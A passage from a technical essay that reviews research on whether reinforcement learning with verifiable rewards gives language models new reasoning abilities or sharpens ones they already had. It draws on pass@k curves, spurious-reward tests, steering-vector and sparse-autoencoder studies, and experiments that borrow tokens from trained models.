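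People on both sides of the argument cite this result. Those who think reasoning needs a separate training signal point out that a reward for correct answers raised accuracy fivefold without any human examples of reasoning. But almost any post-training would have produced part of that rise. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base model with more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%.

Those who credit pretraining can cite the same paper, which concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. RLVR evidently needed something from the larger base models that these smaller ones lacked.

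To tell whether R1-Zero gained new abilities or used old ones more reliably, we need to know what a base model can already solve given many attempts.

### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics with Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, using the RLVR versions that Zeng and colleagues had released. They also tested two other reward-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which were especially good at AIME problems. The tests ranged from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions, with up to 1,024 samples per problem and no worked examples in the prompt. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with diagrams, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

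The reward-trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, reward-trained models that were nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt also ended up behind.

A small example shows how such curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts. After RLVR, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and the other four on only 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to about 65%. The model is far more useful for a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve four problems that it could previously solve with many attempts.

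Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the reward-trained version solved one problem that the base model did not and missed four that the base model solved.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

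| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit for new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, the model improved a lot on the problems it was practising but only a little on new ones, and pass@256 fell by another 4.4 points. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested, three slightly raised pass@256 on the new problems. The narrowing in this experiment therefore came mainly from long practice on a small set of problems.

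Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already sample, and that current methods add no fundamentally new reasoning. As further evidence, they report that the base model gave solutions written by its reward-trained version about the same probability per token as its own more typical solutions. They tested only two AIME problems this way, so the crossing curves are the stronger evidence.

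*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same thing on easier problems. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but solved after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem, and a single random sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that as training continued, a model's solutions to its training problems narrowed to a few rigid patterns, with less variation in their mathematical expressions.

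Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. In tests by Yue and colleagues, the resulting model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar contrast at 32 billion parameters, where a Qwen base model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RLVR and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's solutions instead. Evidently, a model can learn more than it did through RLVR. But R1 was itself trained partly with rewards, so the smaller model's gain includes abilities that reward training had developed in a larger one.

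### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for these comparisons at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. A base model that produces varied and careless answers could therefore look more capable than a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing. They had it answer the AIME problems without writing out any working, removed the 12 that it occasionally got right this way, and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base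 model had one for five of six, and the reward-trained model for four of six. The curves usually crossed in programming too, where a guess is unlikely to pass the unit tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ samples has both the right answer and a correct, complete chain of thought. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RLVR, stayed ahead of its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024. On this measure, RLVR did extend what the model could solve.

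They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding answers alone should improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the probability of a right answer when it does, and $\beta$ the probability of a right answer when it doesn't. In a large group of samples, the average standardised rewards, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed reasoning}.$$

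Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its responses ($p_c = 0.2$), and reaches the right answer 90% of the time when its reasoning is correct ($\alpha = 0.9$) and 10% of the time when it isn't ($\beta = 0.1$). After rewards are normalised by their mean and standard deviation, the average is about +1.46 for responses with correct reasoning and −0.36 for the others. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though it also rewards lucky answers.

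The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. It explains why correct reasoning should become more common, but coverage of the hardest problems could still shrink. The evidence for better coverage therefore comes from the measured curves, which depend on the judge.

Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning and confirmed the model's reliability by hand. That model was trained on R1's solutions, so it may favor the long, explicit working of reward-trained models. A base model could also fail the completeness test for skipping a routine step. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues avoid this problem but cover too few cases to rule out a moderate advantage for either model. A large set of problems with formally checked proofs would be a better test, because neither guessing nor the judge's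 bias could affect the result.

### When a success is very rare

Even a sound solution may not show much ability if it turns up once in several hundred attempts. Someone who generates 1,000 solutions needs a reliable checker to find the one that works. A majority vote doesn't help much when right answers are rare. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting among 64 samples raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. So for most practical purposes, RLVR gives people something they didn't have before.

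If a model produces a complete, sound solution once in 200 attempts, pretraining must have supplied most of what the solution required, because choosing tokens at random was unlikely to produce it. This inference gets weaker as successes get rarer, and there is no natural point at which a success rate becomes too low to count as an ability. Yue and colleagues rely on their base models' success within 1,024 attempts, which is a practical limit.

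*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RLVR could go beyond that range while only improving skills the model already has. A long solution fails if any essential step fails, so small improvements at each step multiply. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises that rate to 95%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. At pass@128, the problem would probably go from unsolved to routinely solved, although the model had learned no new kind of step.

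This is a plausible account of much of what RLVR does. It suggests that whether RLVR sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones depends partly on whether we look at individual steps or whole problems. The model becomes more reliable at individual steps and can then solve whole problems that it previously could not. But the account assumes that the base model can already perform every step at least some of the time, and that practice on easy problems improves the same steps in hard ones. Some problems also require an idea that the model has almost no chance of producing, and better routine steps won't help much with those.

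### Longer training

Most early comparisons used far less reward training than R1-Zero, so the limits they found might only reflect short runs. The clearest case for this came in May 2025 from *ProRL*, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but periodically replaced the starting model with a more recent version as the reference point, so that the model being trained could keep changing.

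On some of the logic puzzles, the starting model failed in every sample, while the trained model succeeded regularly. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@128 stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so ProRL shows what long reinforcement learning adds to a model already trained to reason, rather than what pretraining alone had left out.

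More training steps do not always widen coverage. In the table above, pass@256 fell as training continued. Results in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggest that the choice of problems may explain the difference. The paper took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. A fair number became solvable, including some from a test set the model had not trained on. But a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the gains did not show up in overall pass@256.

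Selecting problems that a model has failed can create false gains. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. The paper includes an analysis of this sampling noise, and a further experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The more often the model already solved the training problems, the larger the decline could be. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training on problems the model can already solve.

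These results count against the strongest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still defends a similar claim, arguing that ordinary RLVR can exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution contains, but needs outside help such as search or distillation to expand it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary RLVR makes no progress on problems the model never solves, and proposes arranging the training problems in a curriculum to get around this. Both positions follow from the coverage requirement described earlier, but they disagree about whether training on easier problems can make the model able to solve harder ones.

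Small models have also given mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so coverage did not narrow. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RLVR. The high starting pass@256 supports that for most problems, but the 2.4-point increase can't be evidence that the model already knew how to solve the newly solved problems.

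*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that a short training run mostly taught a model to format its answers. When training continued for another 2,000 steps after the scores had apparently levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scoring rule meant to ignore formatting.

Some gains in long reinforcement learning runs come from letting the model write longer solutions. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 62% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps after Nvidia raised its response limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The average solution grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and then both score and length levelled off. The model had learned to use the extra length, but this kind of result can't show whether it had also learned new methods.

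There is less evidence from larger models. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the cost of RLVR had kept most studies to models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of R1-Zero. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the RLVR model solved 74.3% of GSM8K's test problems and the fine-tuned model only 17.8%. The gap was much smaller at 32 billion. *LUMOS* takes this as a sign that RLVR builds real ability in small models and mostly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. That may be right, but a comparison with fine-tuning doesn't measure how much RLVR added to the base model, and GSM8K is easy enough that a 32-billion-parameter model has little room to improve.

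### From 0% to 100% on an invented task

ProRL's mixture of tasks makes it hard to tell which part of the training led to a new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test around Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of device in the factory removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories in text and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

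In one family of puzzles, the task is to design a factory that accepts only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers made 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, or 12,800 attempts in total. If its success rate was the same on every puzzle, that rate was very probably below about one in 4,000.

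Ordinary RLVR, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, got nowhere. The researchers then divided the training into two stages:

1. The model earned partial credit for the share of tests its program passed. After about 100 steps this score stopped improving, and fewer than 1% of programs passed every test.
2. From there, the reward went only to programs that passed every test. For about 450 further steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then climbed steeply, and the trained model eventually solved every test puzzle.

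Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. If the first stage had raised the success rate to only one in 10,000, the model would still have produced a complete solution about once every 13 steps, and the second stage could reinforce it. At the starting model's rate, complete solutions may have been too rare to get training going. Partial credit therefore only needs to make complete solutions common enough for the ordinary reward to work.

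Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit. After training the model on some basic puzzles, the researchers had it practise either recognising more general colour patterns or treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two sets were about equally difficult, but only practice with patterns prepared the model for the target family. On a harder family, even the model's partial-credit score soon stopped improving, and it never produced a complete solution.

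Sun and colleagues also tested how far newly learned skills carried over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After reward training on separate skills, the model could often combine two of them, succeeding on 60–70% of some combinations it had almost never managed before. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the motion repeat.

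The Manufactoria result is strong evidence that RLVR can take a model well beyond what it could do in 128 attempts. The new skill may have built on existing ones, because the model could already write programs, follow the rules in the prompt and reason about patterns. Earlier post-training may have supplied some of those skills, since the starting model was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, not a base model. The test shows that this model needed a separate training signal for this task, but a base model might have needed more help and a larger model might have needed less.

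### A thousand examples, or one

Other experiments suggest that a little post-training can bring out much more of a model's ability. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long solutions written by a Google reasoning model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep the model from finishing early. The same prompt also helped base models notice planted errors.

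In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 817 carefully chosen solutions and reported 57.1%. They argue that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. To test this, they fine-tuned a model of the same size from the older Qwen1.5 family on the same examples, and it reached only about 10%. This supports their view that the earlier training matters, although the two starting models also differed in post-training.

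A thousand long solutions contain several million tokens, but they probably taught the student little mathematics. They taught it to try an approach, check it, and change course if it fails. The results therefore fit well with the idea that training elicits abilities the student already had. However, both sets of solutions drew on models that had already learned to reason with rewards, a training signal separate from pretraining.

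RLVR needs no demonstrations, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it with only one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a question about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about as much as after training on some 1,200 problems. The model soon solved the sail problem nearly every time, but its accuracy on other problems kept improving.

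One problem can't teach a model how to solve hundreds of others in algebra, geometry and probability, so the gain suggests that the model already had some of that ability. But the researchers estimate that 29 of the 37.6 points came from presenting answers in a form the scoring program could read. The other 8.6 points still show that a tiny amount of data can improve reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of hidden ability than the full gain would be.

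### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model already knows, it may work even when the rewards are wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with deliberately bad ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, by 24.1 points when the model was rewarded only for matching wrong answers, and by 21.4 points when rewards were random.

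Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from the model and the training algorithm. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python-like code in about 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. The solutions with code were more accurate than those without it. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in more than 90% of its solutions. The researchers concluded that training had strengthened a useful habit the model already had.

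They trace this effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a positive reward stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and a negative reward stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards therefore raise the probabilities of common tokens slightly more than they lower them, which makes the model's usual behaviour even more common. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

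Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from such rewards, and some got worse. Their common habits were evidently less useful on these problems. This matters because nearly all the evidence in this section comes from Qwen models. If even random rewards raise a Qwen model's score by 20 points, a new training method has to beat random rewards, preferably on several model families, before its gains count as evidence that the method works.

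Correct rewards still matter, since they gave the largest gain even in this experiment. Random rewards could hardly have taught a model to solve the Manufactoria puzzles, which it failed every time when it relied on its existing habits. But the experiment does show that an increase in accuracy after RLVR does not by itself prove that a model learned from the rewards.

Many reported gains are also less reliable than they appear. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several reward-trained versions of a small model that had learned from R1. It found no statistically significant improvement in one version, which had reportedly gained 10–15% on competition problems. Two others improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025. Only one, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points.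 Pan and colleagues add that the algorithm, data and sampling method can all affect the score, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to better reasoning.

### What unknown pretraining data can hide

Comparing a model before and after RLVR can show that the training made a solution more common, or even made one possible. Because the comparison starts after pretraining, it can't show where the base model's part of the ability came from.

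Some of the Qwen models' apparent reasoning ability may come from having seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but never did so for a set of newer problems. If a model has seen a problem with its solution, a correct answer in one of 256 samples may be a memory that RLVR makes easier to retrieve. The resulting improvement would look the same as if RLVR had elicited a reasoning ability.

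R1-Zero's results may also depend on what its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the paper acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that the large amount of mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for RLVR to select from. Without such text, the model might have produced far fewer solutions for the same rewards to reinforce.

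DeepSeek tried to rule out part of this by repeating the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 steps of RLVR, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of the 2025 ones, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. These gains can't depend on reasoning copied from o1, but they could still depend on answers from earlier chat models and on training text that Qwen2-Math's developers had chosen for mathematics.

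That second point may help explain why this model improved when DeepSeek's earlier attempts with small models had failed. DeepSeek attributes those failures to the models' limited capacity, but Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than one of those models. The text a model is trained on may matter as much as its size. Neither experiment can separate the two effects, because the models also differ in many other ways. To separate them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts whose contents they know, then apply the same reinforcement learning rewards to all of them.

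## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model at what RLVR contributes. If a base model can already reason and RLVR only makes it do so reliably, a small change to the base model while it generates text should reproduce much of the gain. If RLVR instead builds something new, such changes should mostly fail.

The argument holds only if the small change doesn't itself supply the ability. Changing a single token could be enough to reveal an answer, so what the researchers took from the trained model matters as well as how much of the gain they reproduced.

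### Steering with a few vectors

As a transformer reads a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a certain kind of behaviour. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering vectors could make base models perform like the reasoning models trained from them. They used nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models had learned through RLVR and four by imitating R1's solutions. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

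The researchers first sorted reasoning steps into types with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few of its features at a time. Each feature therefore tends to represent a recurring pattern, which people can often identify by reading the text that activates it.

To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence in the reasoning models' answers to about 12,000 exam questions, and settled on 5 to 15 features per model. A language model read example sentences and gave the features names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers". For one model, a person labeled all 15 features without seeing these names. Eight of the labels fully matched the language model's names, and six partly matched.

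The steering had two stages:

1. The researchers ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the tokens that the base model would have chosen differently. For each type of step, they trained a vector that made the reasoning model's tokens more probable when added to the base model's activations. A small extra network set the strength of each push.
2. To solve new problems, both models read the same text. Where they agreed on the most likely next token, the program wrote it. Where they disagreed, the program used the reasoning model's activations to pick a type of step, then added the matching vector to the base model, which chose the token.

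With the models trained by RLVR, steering closed 76% of the gap in accuracy on average over three sets of mathematical problems, although it touched only about 5–12% of tokens. It did much less for the models that had imitated R1. The paper gives 11% for these, which fits its detailed results only if QwQ-32B is included. The other four average about 8%. These are the results on MATH-500 for some of the pairs:

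| Reasoning model | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| RLVR, 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| RLVR, 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| RLVR, 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of R1, 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new kinds. They acknowledge that the figures after imitation may instead be low because their vectors failed to capture what those models had learned.

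Their control experiments support the first half of the conclusion. When they picked the type of step at random, steering closed only 20–28% of the gap. When they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, the base model did worse than with no steering at all. The vectors also have little room to store mathematics, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 15 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or about 23,000 numbers in total.

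But the average of 76% makes the case look stronger than it is. GSM8K, which is easy, raises the average, as do the two smallest models, for which steering closed between 71% and 107% of the gap. For the two larger models, steering closed only 49–60% of the gap on the harder MATH problems. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one, so something other than mathematical ability was probably lowering its score, and steering may have fixed that too.

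The method also depends on the reasoning model to determine where to steer and which type of step to use. Its solutions also supplied the training signal for the vectors and their strength. The experiment shows that a base model can carry out many of the right steps when something else picks them, but it can't show whether the base model could have picked them itself.

### Formatting and arithmetic

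*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks more closely at how much of a gain can come from presentation. It mainly studies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and from later points in its RLVR training, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, and breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

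The researchers then steered the starting model by adding the strengthened features to it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RLVR. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Steering therefore mostly improved formatting in this test, although the paper's abstract claims that it recovers around 80% of the gain from RLVR.

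They also found a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. Turning up the arithmetic features in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR, which suggests that RLVR does more than turn up those features.

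This result seems to conflict with another from the same paper. As the previous section described, the base model could solve all 29 of the GSM8K problems that RLVR had fixed, given 64 attempts at each. That suggests the base model already had the ability, but the failed injection suggests that RLVR did more than activate it. Longer training also raised accuracy even when the scoring ignored format, so the gains from RLVR went beyond the early changes in formatting.

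The two results are compatible because they test different things. Sampling 64 times shows that the base model sometimes completes a solution, while the injection tests whether one constant push makes it do so reliably. The researchers noticed that the arithmetic features stayed active while the trained model wrote, but faded in the base model. A model could have every skill a solution needs and still fail because it doesn't keep using them at the right moments. A constant push wouldn't fix that. Venhoff and colleagues changed the push from step to step and had much more success, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models and scoring methods differed.

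In the same paper, prompting came closer to matching RLVR on easier problems than on harder ones. Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after RLVR. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR. Eliciting the base model's ability with prompts therefore explains nearly all of RLVR's gain on the easier problems and about a third of it on the harder ones.

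### Where the model is unsure

If RLVR mostly changes which step a model takes next, its effects should be concentrated at the points where several next steps are plausible. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for these points by measuring the entropy of each prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j},$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. If a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.056. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

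Of the more than one million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens, where the model's predictions were least certain, were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of formulas.

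Wang and colleagues then ran RLVR on three base models, but updated the parameters using only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. On average over six sets of math problems, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as with ordinary RLVR (54.2% against 53.7%), and the 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate (70.7% against 66.6%). The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when they trained it on only the other 80% of tokens.

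Part of this follows from how the training works. When a model samples a token that had probability $p$, training changes that token's score by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. The change is therefore 75 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.25 as for one with a probability of 0.99, so near-certain tokens could never have contributed much. That doesn't explain why leaving them out helped the larger models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to better exploration.

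After 1,360 steps of RLVR on a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the fifth of positions where the model was most uncertain were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth. By chance, the overlap would be 20%. After pretraining alone, the model was already uncertain at nearly the same points, and RLVR changed what it did there.

Evidence from outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so the researchers had to fine-tune it on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model before RLVR. Training on the tokens where the model was uncertain still gave better results, but the scores were so low that the researchers considered the result less convincing.

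### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on power sampling and the opening word "Alright" was discussed earlier, ran the most direct tests of these explanations. They made a series of changes to how Qwen3-4B-Base writes and compared its results on 120 AIME problems with those of the same model after RLVR.

| Change to the base model | Correct with one attempt |
|---|---|
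| None | 10.0% |
| Power sampling at points where the two models probably differ | 9.8% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token wherever the models' top choices differ | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's top token wherever the top choices differ | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% |
| None, but after RLVR | 19.3% |

Using the trained model's choices for about 4% of the tokens and the base model's for the rest recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. On MATH-500, the same method recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had already found that RLVR substantially changes only a small fraction of a model's next-token predictions.

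The other rows rule out simpler explanations of what RLVR did to this model. Making likely text likelier didn't help on these problems, even at the points that mattered most. A better opening accounts for about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's choices at the disputed points added 5.2 points to the effect of the opening, while using the original model's top choices added only 1.5, so the gain didn't come just from replacing random sampling with the model's best guess.

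Reflecting more often was also not enough for the base model. After RLVR, the model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3, but forcing the base model to write the word made its performance worse. In another version of the test, a rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 solutions that received six or more insertions were wrong.

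A well-placed "Wait" can help the base model catch a mistake. One problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. After adding these to get 118, the base model would have started a new section, but the trained model chose "Wait", followed by a remark about checking for overlap. The base model then did most of the check itself, found that $(0, 0)$ belonged to both families, and correctly answered 117. It had failed in all 16 attempts on its own, but succeeded in 10 with tokens from the trained model.

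On a geometry problem, the same substitution led the model to generate a doubt about its assumption that a rhombus's diagonals lay along the axes. The doubt was justified, but the model still used the assumption and got the wrong answer. Stopping at the right moment helps only if the model can then do the check and act on the result.

Although only 4% of tokens were borrowed from the trained model, that came to about 250 in a typical solution, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. In the 38 solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary words, and only 2.6% were openings or signs of reflection. About 2%, or five per solution, were numbers. Some of these numbers corrected values that broke the rules of the problem, so the trained model sometimes supplied a result as well as a direction.

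Borrowing the trained model's choices caused less loss of variety than RLVR did. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the trained model probably isn't. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require all of the narrowing that RLVR causes.

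### Is knowing when to check part of reasoning?

Venhoff and colleagues sum up their findings as a difference between knowing how to reason and knowing when. The later results suggest a finer distinction. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty is a very good guide to where RLVR changes its predictions. When they compared a position that had a large change with one that didn't, the base model was less certain at the first about 95% of the time. Its uncertainty therefore already indicates where a choice is open, but it can't reliably pick which option to take.

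Calling this elicitation understates what the training adds, even though the base model can carry out nearly all the steps and sometimes chooses them correctly unaided. Deliberate reasoning also includes deciding when to check, revise or abandon a step. Similarly, a beginner who knows how every chess piece moves can make any move that a grandmaster makes, but still has to learn which moves to choose.

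The comparison overstates the case a little, because these base models already have some judgement. They recover from some planted errors without a cue, and they find correct solutions to many problems in a few dozen attempts. Pretraining, including any solutions by other models in the text, seems to have given them most of the individual steps and a weak sense of when to use them. RLVR made that sense much stronger. On easy problems, the weak sense plus a good prompt is nearly enough, but on competition problems the improvement in judgement, a central part of reasoning well, accounts for most of the gain.

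Zhang and colleagues suggest a sharper test of the "when" explanation. It would keep only the borrowed tokens that signal reflection, where the trained model placed them, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts such tokens equally often. If well-timed reflection alone recovered most of the gain, the main thing the model learned from RLVR would be when to reflect. That is doubtful because a large share of the replacements are ordinary words.

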